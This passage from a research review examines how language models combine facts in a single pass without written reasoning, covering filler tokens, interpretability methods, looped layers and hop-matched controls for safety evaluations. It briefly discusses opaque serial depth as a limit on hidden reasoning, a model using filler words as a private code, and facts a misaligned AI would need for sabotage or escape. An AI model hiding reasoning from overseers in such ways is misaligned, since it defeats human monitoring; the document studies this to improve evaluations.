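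Composition was much easier when the facts were in the prompt, as Detkov and colleagues also found. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables that listed every possible value for each hop, so the model only had to match entries. With the material repeated, the model made no errors on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of the four-hop questions right.

### Sums and chains

Some questions need several facts that don't depend on each other. To add the number of squares on a chessboard to the number of legs on a spider, a model can look up 64 and 8 in either order, or at the same time, and then add them. In a chain, it can't start the second lookup until it has the result of the first. Greenblatt found that models are better at adding the answers to N separate questions than at following a chain of N hops, although the difference was smaller than expected.

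The difference becomes large when the model must use the sum to recall another fact. One set of questions required only the sum of two numerical facts, while a harder set required the element whose atomic number is that sum. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% of the harder questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

A control for an evaluation item has to match both the number of facts the model must combine and how those facts depend on one another. For example, a test of situational awareness might ask a model to combine its developer's name with the current year. If the model can recall the two separately, a control made from a two-hop chain, where the model needs the first fact to find the second, would be too hard.

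An evaluation that accepts approximate numbers could also give a model credit for a calculation it can't do exactly. For sums of six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right answer about 75% of the time, although a typical answer was close to 300.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, that the tester puts between the question and the answer. The model doesn't write any reasoning, but processing these tokens before it answers gives it room for more computation. Repeating the question works similarly.

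Early models gained nothing from this. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered directly, but warns that larger models might differ. They do. Greenblatt measured the first gain in Claude 3 Opus, and the effect is large in some later models:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
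| Two-hop chains | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | Greenblatt |
| Three-hop chains | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% | Greenblatt |
| Two-hop chains | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | Greenblatt |
| Three-hop chains | Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 7% | Greenblatt |
| Competition mathematics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | Greenblatt |
| Last letter of a state capital's name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | Brauer and colleagues |
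| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |

One reader of Greenblatt's mathematics study suggested that filler might raise scores because the longer prompt signals that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 and found that the gain comes from the filler tokens themselves. The model scored 45.2% without filler and 45.8% when the prompt announced filler but contained none. It scored 50.4% with unannounced filler, and 51.1% both with the original wording and when the prompt called the filler "distractor tokens".

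The content of the filler makes little difference, as long as it isn't disruptive. Dots and lorem ipsum placeholder text helped Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped DeepSeek V3 less than ordered ones, with scores about 10 points lower on one task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model hasn't seen the question yet.

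More filler helps only up to a limit. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% when the prompt included counting to 100, but only to 55.5% with counting to 1,000. Repeating the question helped the best Anthropic models about as much as filler did, and helped weaker models more reliably. On competition problems, including five copies of the problem raised the score of Qwen3 235B, an open model, from 31.6% to 35.8%, whereas filler made no clear difference.

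Filler can also lower accuracy. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that counting to 500 improved Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, from 77%, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about scheming by 14 points. A small average gain can also include both corrected answers and new errors. When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two facts, filler corrected about 9% of the answers but raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so it must have changed roughly 6% from right to wrong.

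### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He told the models to give the final answer as their first token. He ran 22 of the prompts 20 times each and the other two 50 times each, for a total of 540 samples per model. The interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and on some it was always right while Sol was almost never right.

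The most informative questions are four versions of one long question, each of which replaces a name in the previous version with a description. An invented series shows the method:

1. Which river flows through Salzburg?
2. Which river flows through the city where Mozart was born?
3. Which river flows through the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born?
4. Which river flows through the city where the composer of the opera with Papageno was born?

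The answer is always the Salzach, but each version adds a hop. Subramani's own series starts from a harder question that already takes several hops. Astra's accuracy fell from 100% on the shortest version to 70%, 62% and 20% on successively longer versions. Sol got 30% on the shortest version and between 0% and 4% on the others. Since the correct answer never changes, a model that gave the same answer regardless of the question should have scored about the same on all four. The fact added in the last version is very well known, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain Astra's drop to 20%.

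The middle two scores are too close to rank. Each comes from 50 attempts, and if the true rate is 70%, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. An extra hop also doesn't always lower accuracy. For another question, Subramani described a country and its national drink instead of naming the drink, and Astra still scored 100%.

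Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. This isn't a composition rate, because the study used only 24 handwritten questions, which is too few, and Subramani didn't report whether the models knew each single fact. Subramani also calls the study unsystematic and suspects that the hop counts in its charts are off by one. The scores can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's because the questions differ. But Subramani invented many of the questions, which makes memorised answers unlikely, and the difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be noise.

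The claim that Astra did no hidden reasoning is less certain, since the evidence is mainly OpenAI's own token count. Subramani points out that the model sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had been reasoning through them. It also never managed to decode a short enciphered message. Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's looped architecture, which runs information through the same layers more than once.

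*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also found a large improvement, although it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. On a benchmark called N-hop lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, including on chains of ten hops. If the benchmark puts the facts in the prompt, as its name suggests, it tests the easier kind of composition. A perfect score also doesn't show where the model's limit is, so testers should lengthen the chains until the model starts to fail.

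### Testing the control under the same conditions

Because the prompt can change a score so much, a tester has to run the evaluation item and its hop-matched control with the same instruction, number of worked examples and amount of filler. Otherwise a difference in their scores may come only from the prompt. If a self-knowledge test includes worked examples and its control doesn't, the model could score 20 points higher on the test without any self-knowledge.

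Filler can also get into an evaluation by accident. Many test prompts put formatting rules or a list of options after the question. Since lorem ipsum works as filler, such text probably does too, and the control should have a similar amount of text in the same place. A model may also write its own filler. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 to write dots or numbers before its answer and not to reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with numbers. Letting a model write a polite opening sentence may therefore also raise its accuracy somewhat, even if the sentence contains no reasoning.

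The best-performing prompt is the right one to use when a tester wants to know the most that composition could contribute. For the wider comparison of models, Greenblatt reported the best result from prompts with filler, repeats or neither. Taking the best of several scores inflates the result slightly, because the top score is partly due to luck. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the composition rate on another.

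## Checking for the intermediate answer inside the network

Even when a question is carefully filtered, the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. To find out, researchers look for the bridge entity in the model's internal activity, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open models.

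### Reading the bridge

For every token, a model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. If a model composes its answer to the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", some hidden state should represent John Lennon before the model outputs "Yoko Ono".

The simplest way to look for a representation of Lennon is the logit lens. A model's final step turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the logit lens applies that step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. A high score for "John" at layer 12 suggests that the model has identified the singer by that layer. The method needs no training, but it works poorly in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in the form that the final step decodes.

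Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a more flexible method called Patchscopes, which turns a hidden state into a description in words:

1. Run the question and copy the hidden state at "Imagine" from one layer.
2. Run a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with the placeholder "x".
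3. Overwrite the hidden state of "x" with the copied one.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it describes John Lennon, the copied state contained enough to identify him.

The researchers tested six open models on two-hop questions built from Wikidata. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer". When a model answered correctly, they could read the bridge at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and usually from early layers. They could read the final answer at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases, mostly from later layers. One would expect this order if the model looks up Lennon first and his spouse second.

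However, the bridge was often just as easy to read when the model got the question wrong. For Llama 3 8B, it was readable 46% of the time for both right and wrong answers. A readable bridge therefore shows that the model has recalled the first fact, but not that the model uses that fact. Brauer and colleagues saw the same thing when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but their sum was missing. A readout like this can help diagnose failures by distinguishing a model that didn't recall the facts from one that recalled them but failed to combine them.

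Patchscopes can also make the bridge seem to appear earlier than it does. After the researcher inserts the copied state, the model's remaining layers process it and may complete a lookup that the original run had only begun. Biran and colleagues also tried inserting the state at every layer, sampled three descriptions each time and counted a single mention of the bridge as a success. This is a reasonable way to test whether the information is present at all, but it can date the information's arrival too early.

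Failing to find the bridge is weak evidence that the model took a shortcut. The logit lens can only detect content that aligns with the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a bridge that is present in another form. The bridge can also be at a token the researcher didn't check. In small models trained on artificial facts, for example, researchers have found every bridge at the last token of the prompt and almost nothing at the tokens before it.

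An evaluator may not know which intermediate answer to look for. For this case, Brauer and colleagues collect the tokens that the logit lens picks out and give the top 50 to a second language model, the judge. The judge guesses what the first model was computing, but is not given the question or the answer. Its top two guesses included the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. Part of that success came from the judge's own reasoning. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, the judge still named both true numbers in 39% of cases, presumably because the lists also contained words such as the names of chemical elements. Without a control like this, an evaluator may credit the first model with steps that the judge worked out.

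### Replacing the bridge: the Dallas experiment

To show that a model uses the bridge, a researcher can replace the bridge's internal representation with that of another entity and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The researchers first needed to find a representation of Texas in the network. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of 30 million "features", many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt, and grouped those with related meanings. In the resulting map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with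 features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

This map describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Each part of the question could therefore be disrupted separately, which would be surprising if the model had stored the whole sentence as one unit.

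Next, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model had to combine the state it now represented with the request for a capital. The result shows that the model has a general second step, which takes a state from the representation the researchers changed and returns its capital.

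Changing the answer by swapping the intermediate features doesn't show that the model normally relies on the intermediate step alone. Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time, and a strong enough intervention could override a shortcut that contributes a lot in an ordinary run. A swap that works at normal levels of activity is therefore better evidence about ordinary behaviour than one that needs several times that level. When the researchers swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

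The Dallas example was also chosen from the successful cases. The researchers say that they got satisfying insight from their maps for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. An evaluator can't use the Dallas result as evidence of how a model answers another question, even a two-hop one about places.

### Choosing what to swap in

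Most researchers don't have labelled features, so they swap whole hidden states instead. This is riskier, because a state copied from another question may contain that question's answer as well as its bridge. If a state from the Oakland question already represented "Sacramento", inserting it could produce "Sacramento" without a second lookup.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of this problem using pairs of tasks that share a first hop, such as giving the antonym of a word in Spanish and giving it in German. They copied a hidden state from a German question into a Spanish question about a different word. If the state had carried only the bridge, the antonym of the word in the German question, the model should have moved towards the Spanish translation of that antonym. The model moved towards the Spanish translation by 0.20 on their measure, but towards the German translation by 0.24. The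 copied state must therefore also have carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

A cleaner option is to copy the bridge entity's representation from a single-hop fact, which has no second hop whose answer could leak into the copy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial facts, then copied the representation of a bridge entity from one fact into a two-hop question that reaches the same entity by another route. Once the model had learned to compose, it usually still answered correctly after the swap, whereas inserting random noise at the same point disrupted its answer. A thorough check would swap in both the same entity from elsewhere, which should leave the answer unchanged, and a different entity, which should change it predictably.

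The same check could work for an evaluation item such as "Who heads the company that trained you?" If a researcher replaced the representation of Anthropic with that of OpenAI and a Claude model then answered "Sam Altman", this would show that the model composes its answer. But the researcher would need a separate test of the first hop to tell whether the model got to Anthropic through knowledge of itself or through a stored sentence.

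### Moving a late state back

A standard model runs its layers once per token, in a fixed order, which can prevent it from combining facts it has learned. Suppose a model identifies Lennon at layer 20, but only layer 10 can retrieve Ono from Lennon. Layer 10 has already run by then. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "John Lennon", and the next pass can use the name from the first layer on.

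Biran and colleagues proposed that many two-hop failures happen this way, which is the "hopping too late" of their title. They tested the idea with a procedure called back-patching:

1. Run a question that the model gets wrong, although it knows both facts, and copy a hidden state from a late layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert that state at the same token, but at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there.

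The procedure only feeds what the later layers produced back into the early layers for further processing, without adding information from outside the model. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

These figures are a best case, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and some may succeed only because they happen to disturb the model in a helpful way. A stricter test would choose one combination using some of the questions and apply it to the rest. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to improve answers, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use.

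Their evidence on timing is also mixed. If late lookups cause failures, the bridge should appear later when the model is wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average for wrong answers and layer 8.9 for right ones. But in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers, and in a third the difference was only 0.2 layers. Back-patching shows that another pass through the early layers can fix many failures, but the bridge appearing too late is only one possible reason.

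### Answers that appear before the bridge

Biran and colleagues describe the bridge entity as appearing in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order in *Layer-Order Inversion*, on questions with up to four hops. They used Patchscopes to look for the earliest layer at which they could read each entity in two open models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B.

On two-hop questions, Llama 3's average results matched the earlier account, with the bridge first becoming readable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Their statement that it doesn't occur on two-hop questions is true only of the averages. Among individual questions for which they could read both entities, the answer came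 before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

The reversal of the averages is less certain than these percentages suggest. Patchscopes sometimes produces common names at random when it reads early layers, so the researchers repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question. In Llama 3, the gap for four-hop questions then almost disappeared, with the answer appearing at layer 5.8 on average and the bridge at layer 5.9. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared well after the first bridge even without this filter.

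Even so, the many individual cases need explaining. A 32-layer model is unlikely to have completed four lookups by layer 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that it recalls likely answers directly from the wording of the question, while a slower hop-by-hop process may run alongside. In simplified form, they treat the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop route) × P(answer | hop route) + P(direct route) × P(answer | direct route).

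The direct route resembles the shortcuts that test writers try to exclude. Liu and colleagues chose their questions by whether the model knew each fact, not by whether it could guess the answer, so many of the early answers may come from associations. Evaluators therefore have reason to suspect a shortcut when an answer is readable before its bridge, but this isn't evidence that models compose facts in the wrong order.

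An early answer may also have little influence on the model's final answer. The researchers disturbed individual hidden states and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens of the question, where the early answers appear, did more damage than disturbing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, it did much less damage. The weaker model seems to rely more on the early answer.

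Liu and colleagues argue that back-patching, which moves a late state into an early layer, may strengthen the early hint instead of giving the model time for a second lookup. Back-patching alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model would give more right answers under either one. Swapping the bridge in the moved state for a different one could help. If the final answer changes to match, the model must be doing the second lookup.

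### One model, two mechanisms

Khandelwal and Pavlick's results also suggest that models have more than one route to the answer. Using the logit lens on Llama 3 3B, they scored each correctly answered question from 0 to 1 for how clearly the intermediate answer appeared. The score was below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of these questions, so the intermediate answer usually appeared either clearly or hardly at all. Across tasks, the score explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

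The model's mechanism depended heavily on the task. The bridge was clear in almost every question that asked for an antonym in Spanish and absent from almost every question that asked for a film director's year of birth. The researchers linked this difference to how the model represents inputs and answers as points in a high-dimensional space. For some tasks, adding the same shift to any input gives a point close to the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the less sign of a bridge they found, and this relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks.

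Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts may have encouraged the direct route. To avoid pushing the model towards composition, they showed it ten pairs, such as a film title and a year, followed by a new title, and left it to infer the relation. Biran and colleagues spelled out both hops in the question, as most evaluation items do, so evaluators will probably see the bridge more often than Khandelwal and Pavlick did. Evaluators still have to check each type of question separately, because the network can process two questions with the same logical structure differently.

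### Why the right order is not enough

Balesni and colleagues tested whether storing facts in the right layers would fix the problem, using the invented spouses and birthplaces that their models had failed to combine. They first pointed out that misordered facts alone couldn't explain why accuracy was at chance. If a model stored facts at random depths, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%.

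They then trained Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages. In the first, they trained only layers 0 to 12, on who was married to whom. In the second, they trained only layers 12 to 24, on where each spouse was born. In the third, they trained all the layers on two-hop questions about other people. They went through the stages twice so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier material. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

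In another experiment, they tried to make the bridge appear in the right place by adding a training penalty whenever the hidden state at layer 10 failed to represent the spouse at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse". One version required the spouse's name to be readable there with the logit lens, and another required the state to resemble a stored representation of the spouse. This also failed to produce composition.

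The likely reason is that the upper layers never learned to make the second lookup for some facts, which is how Zhang and colleagues explained the failures of their small model. In that model, the bridge was in place by layer 5 of 8, even on questions the model got wrong, so layers remained for the second lookup. They confirmed their explanation by training only the upper layers on those facts. They presented each fact as a pair of hidden states instead of words, and never showed the model how to combine it with another. Performance on the failed questions improved substantially.

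This supports part of the account by Biran and colleagues, who also suggested that late layers may lack the knowledge for the second hop. It could also explain why the staged training failed. Balesni and colleagues put the second facts into later layers using sentences that explicitly named the spouse, which may not have trained those layers to use a spouse the model had only inferred. Back-patching would help in either case, because it sends the bridge to early layers that can already use it.

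A model that composes in one pass may therefore need to store the same fact in more than one place. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much information transformers of different sizes could learn. The results fit the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without CoT, but only once if it can write out the steps.

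### How many hops fit into one pass

Each hop has to start after the previous one has finished, so a longer chain should need more layers. Yao, Du and colleagues studied this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. Their larger dataset had 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The models were trained on each individual fact and some of the possible multi-hop questions, then tested on questions that weren't in the training data.

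With enough training, the model got every test question right, even with four hops. To examine how it did this, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one from a question that differed in only one intermediate person, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first person had the most effect at layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect at deeper layers. This is the hop-by-hop process in its clearest form, but the model had been trained only on such questions.

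The amount of practice rose steeply with the number of hops:

| Hops | Possible questions | Practice questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they tried only a few amounts of data, so the figures are rough, and three points are too few to establish an exact curve. The likely cause they identified is that, with 20 relations, each extra hop multiplies the number of possible combinations by 20. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, so the variety of chains was more of a problem than their length.

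Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop examples it needed from 2,000,000 to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

The claim that the number of layers must grow linearly rests mainly on a theorem. For a model with L layers that answers questions with k hops, Yao and colleagues prove that, for some sets of relations,

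L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits used for each number in the network, d is the size of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where the model directs its attention. It works by counting how much information about the chain of relations can reach the end of the prompt. With more hops, there can be more possible chains to tell apart, and each layer can pass on only a limited amount.

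The theorem gives the direction of the relationship but no useful limit. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and a hidden state of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires at most one layer for any chain an evaluator would write. The practical evidence that hops use up layers comes from the experiments, in which people later in the chain mattered at deeper layers.

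An evaluator also cannot calculate how many hops a model can do by dividing its number of layers by a fixed number per hop. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues first found the bridge at about layer 27 of 80 and the answer only about four layers later. The small GPT-2 learned to answer four-hop questions perfectly, while every model in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* was at or near chance on them. Those models are far larger, but they had to combine natural facts that they had probably seldom been trained to combine. Depth limits the number of hops a model can do, and training probably determines how close it gets to that limit.

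### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, raise the accuracy of some recent models. In a standard transformer, they let the model do more computation in parallel but don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. At layer 30, the model can use what it computed for earlier tokens up to layer 29, and filler tokens only add more positions at each layer. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write a new token that depends on that result. Dots that a tester puts in the prompt can't carry a result because they are the same whatever the model computes.

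Brauer and colleagues found that in DeepSeek V3, the position where the model answers draws directly on the question when there is no filler. With filler, the model moves information from the question to the filler tokens and from there to the answer. When the model had to add two facts, the first number was easiest to read in the early filler tokens and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

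The researchers also showed that the model uses this information. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and copied only the stored information at the filler tokens from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place on average among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore contribute to the answer, though the model evidently gets much of its information elsewhere.

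On systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler tokens in the same order of layers as without filler. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the view that filler spreads an ordinary single pass over more positions. It doesn't explain why filler also helps with chains, where one lookup needs the result of another. The extra positions may let the model finish the first lookup at an earlier layer or do it more reliably, but nobody has shown this.

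### Looped layers and opaque serial depth

A looped transformer runs the hidden states through the same layers twice, so an intermediate answer found in the late layers on the first pass is available to the early layers on the second. The model can also use the same stored fact for either hop, so it doesn't need to learn the fact twice.

Zhang and colleagues tested a looped version of their eight-layer model, in which the upper four layers used the same weights as the lower four. On the questions that the standard model always failed, the looped model got 97% right when the first fact had appeared in composed examples, and 84% when neither fact had. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. The signal still passed through eight layers, so the improvement came from reusing knowledge, not from extra steps. Looping more often, or looping a full-sized model, would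 also add steps.

Opaque serial depth is a measure of how many steps a model can take out of sight. It is the length of the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that the model can carry out without passing through text that people can read. The exact number depends on what counts as one step. Counting each layer as one step, a 60-layer model would compare with some variants as follows:

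| Design | Longest chain before a readable token |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 60 |
| Standard model with 300 filler tokens in the prompt | 60 |
| All 60 layers run twice | 120 |
| Final hidden state fed back as input four times | 300 |

The last design is a latent chain of thought, in which hidden states replace written reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined one such model, CODI, on artificial tasks that require sequential calculations. With two or three hops, the hidden steps contained the intermediate results, but the last input often reached the answer by a more direct route. Even a model built to reason in hidden steps may therefore use them for only part of the calculation.

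Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much hidden reasoning a model can do, and is only weak evidence of how much it will do. The limit also holds only if people can understand the text the model writes. If a model used its choice of filler words as a private code, each word could carry a result to the next pass, and the true limit would be higher.

OpenAI's count of zero reasoning tokens for GPT-6 Astra covers only text, and a looped model could run its layers many times per token without changing that count. Subramani describes Astra as looped and suggests that looping explains its longer chains. That explanation is plausible, but extra ordinary layers or more training on combining facts could produce similar scores. The scores and token count are not enough to work out Astra's opaque serial depth, which would require the number of layers and loops, and only OpenAI can confirm those.

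Outsiders also can't read or replace the hidden states of Astra or any other closed model. An evaluator can ask the developer to run a swap like the one from Texas to California on the evaluation items. Without the developer's help, the evaluator has to use the model's answers alone to estimate how much of a score could be due to composition.

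## Working out what score composition alone would produce

An evaluator who can't look inside a model can still use hop-matched controls to estimate how it would score on an evaluation if it only joined facts. This estimate provides P(S | R), the harder term in the ratio P(S | X) / P(S | R), where R is the rival explanation that the model composes facts well but lacks the ability X.

Bean and colleagues recommend adjusting benchmark scores so that models don't lose marks for missing background knowledge. An adjustment for composition has to account for marks that a model gains from it.

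### The procedure

1. Write each item as a chain of hops and mark the hop that needs the claimed ability. In "you → Anthropic → Dario Amodei", it is the first hop.
2. Ask the model about each hop separately, in several wordings, and record the items for which it knows every fact.
3. For each item, write a control with the same number and kind of hops, none of which needs the ability. Keep only controls whose single facts the model knows.
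4. Run the items and the controls without CoT, using the same prompt for both.
5. Use the controls to predict a score for the items, and compare it with the observed score.

The second step needs care when a fact is about the model itself. A Claude model may have learned the sentence "I was made by Anthropic" without any situational awareness, so the evaluator should count this fact as known. For the question about "Near the summits of Mount", the evaluator can find the first fact by letting the model continue the sentence. The procedure tests whether the model does better on the combined questions than it would by joining such facts in the ordinary way, regardless of how it learned them.

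### The formula

The prediction needs three numbers:

- g, the guessing rate, which is the chance of a right answer when the model has to guess
- k, the share of items for which the model knows every fact
- a, the model's accuracy on matched controls whose facts it knows.

A model that only composes should do as well on the items it has the facts for as it does on the controls. On the other items it has to guess. Its expected score is therefore

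ka + (1 − k)g = g + k(a − g).

The value of a should include lucky guesses, because the model will also guess some of the items correctly. An evaluator who has only the composition rate c, already corrected for guessing, can convert it with a = g + c(1 − g).

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- When the model knows the facts, a control is as hard as the item it matches.
- When the model lacks a fact, it guesses blindly. In practice, it may know enough to rule out some of the options.
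- The guessing rate is the same for items and controls. Four options give 25% only if the right answers don't happen to coincide with the model's favourite guesses. Asking the questions again with the key name removed is a way to check.
- The items are independent of one another. Two hundred items that reuse the same 20 bridge entities contain less information than their number suggests.

An evaluator with results for every item can avoid the second assumption by comparing the controls with only the items whose facts the model knows. The full formula is for cases where only a total score is available.

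### An invented case

Suppose an evaluation has 200 questions with four options each, so g = 0.25. The model knows all the facts for 180 of the questions, so k = 0.90. It answers 140 of 200 matched controls correctly, so a = 0.70. The composition-only score is

0.25 + 0.90 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.655, or 65.5%.

Both the observed score S and the prediction are uncertain, because each depends on a limited number of questions. If the evaluator has checked the facts for every item, k is fixed, and the standard error of the difference is

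√( S(1 − S)/200 + k² × a(1 − a)/200 ).

If the model scores 68%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. The surplus over the prediction is 2.5 points, or about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the model scores 85%, the standard error is 3.9 points and the surplus is 19.5 points, or about 5 standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance.

With 200 questions in each set, the observed score has to be about 74% for the surplus to reach two standard errors. For a surplus of 2.5 points to reach two standard errors, each set would need about 2,500 questions. Few benchmark designers do such calculations. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

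The standard error doesn't cover mistakes in the assumptions. If the model can rule out two of the four options whenever it lacks a fact, it will get half of those 20 questions right instead of a quarter. The composition-only score then rises to 68%, and the small surplus disappears.

### How a poor match misleads

The most important assumption is that the controls are as hard as the items. The table shows how the prediction for the invented case changes when they are not.

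| Controls | Measured a | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 0.70 | 65.5% |
| Open answers instead of four options | 0.60 | 56.5% |
| Both facts newly taught | 0.25 | 25.0% |
| More familiar facts | 0.91 | 84.4% |

Controls that are too hard make composition look weaker than it is, so a model's score can falsely appear to exceed what composition would produce. Balesni and colleagues taught models two new facts in separate documents, and the models performed at chance when they had to combine them. With controls of that kind, a score of 68% would be about 10 standard errors above the prediction, even though composition can account for the whole score when the controls are well matched.

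Controls that are too easy hide a real surplus. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose by 21 points when Greenblatt used more familiar facts. The same rise here would take *a* from 0.70 to 0.91 and nearly eliminate the surplus at 85%. The kind of bridge entity can matter even more, since some models compose far better through countries than through years.

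Familiarity includes how often the facts appear together. A reply in the discussion of Greenblatt's study points out that the facts a misaligned AI would need for sabotage or escape are much more closely associated than the unrelated hops in the dataset. Published composition rates for award winners and atomic numbers are therefore probably too low to serve as a baseline for safety evaluations. A question about the head of an AI company needs a control question about another AI company, preferably one about as prominent in the news.

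The items and the controls also need the same shortcut filters. In the comparison with SOCRATES, shortcuts roughly tripled the measured composition rate. If shortcuts in the controls made a true rate of 20% look like 60%, the predicted score with the values of g and k above would rise from 38.5% to 65.5%, enough to hide a surplus of 27 points.

The answer format affects both the guessing rate and the skills a question tests. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment on whether models are sensitive to grammar. Asking a model which of two sentences was better gave different and often worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to each. The question required an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from being sensitive to it. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require output formats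 that can themselves be difficult for models.

Using an identical prompt for both sets doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing attacks on AI systems, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, the word "you" might lead a model to give a trained disclaimer about being an AI, which would lower its score on the items but not on the controls.

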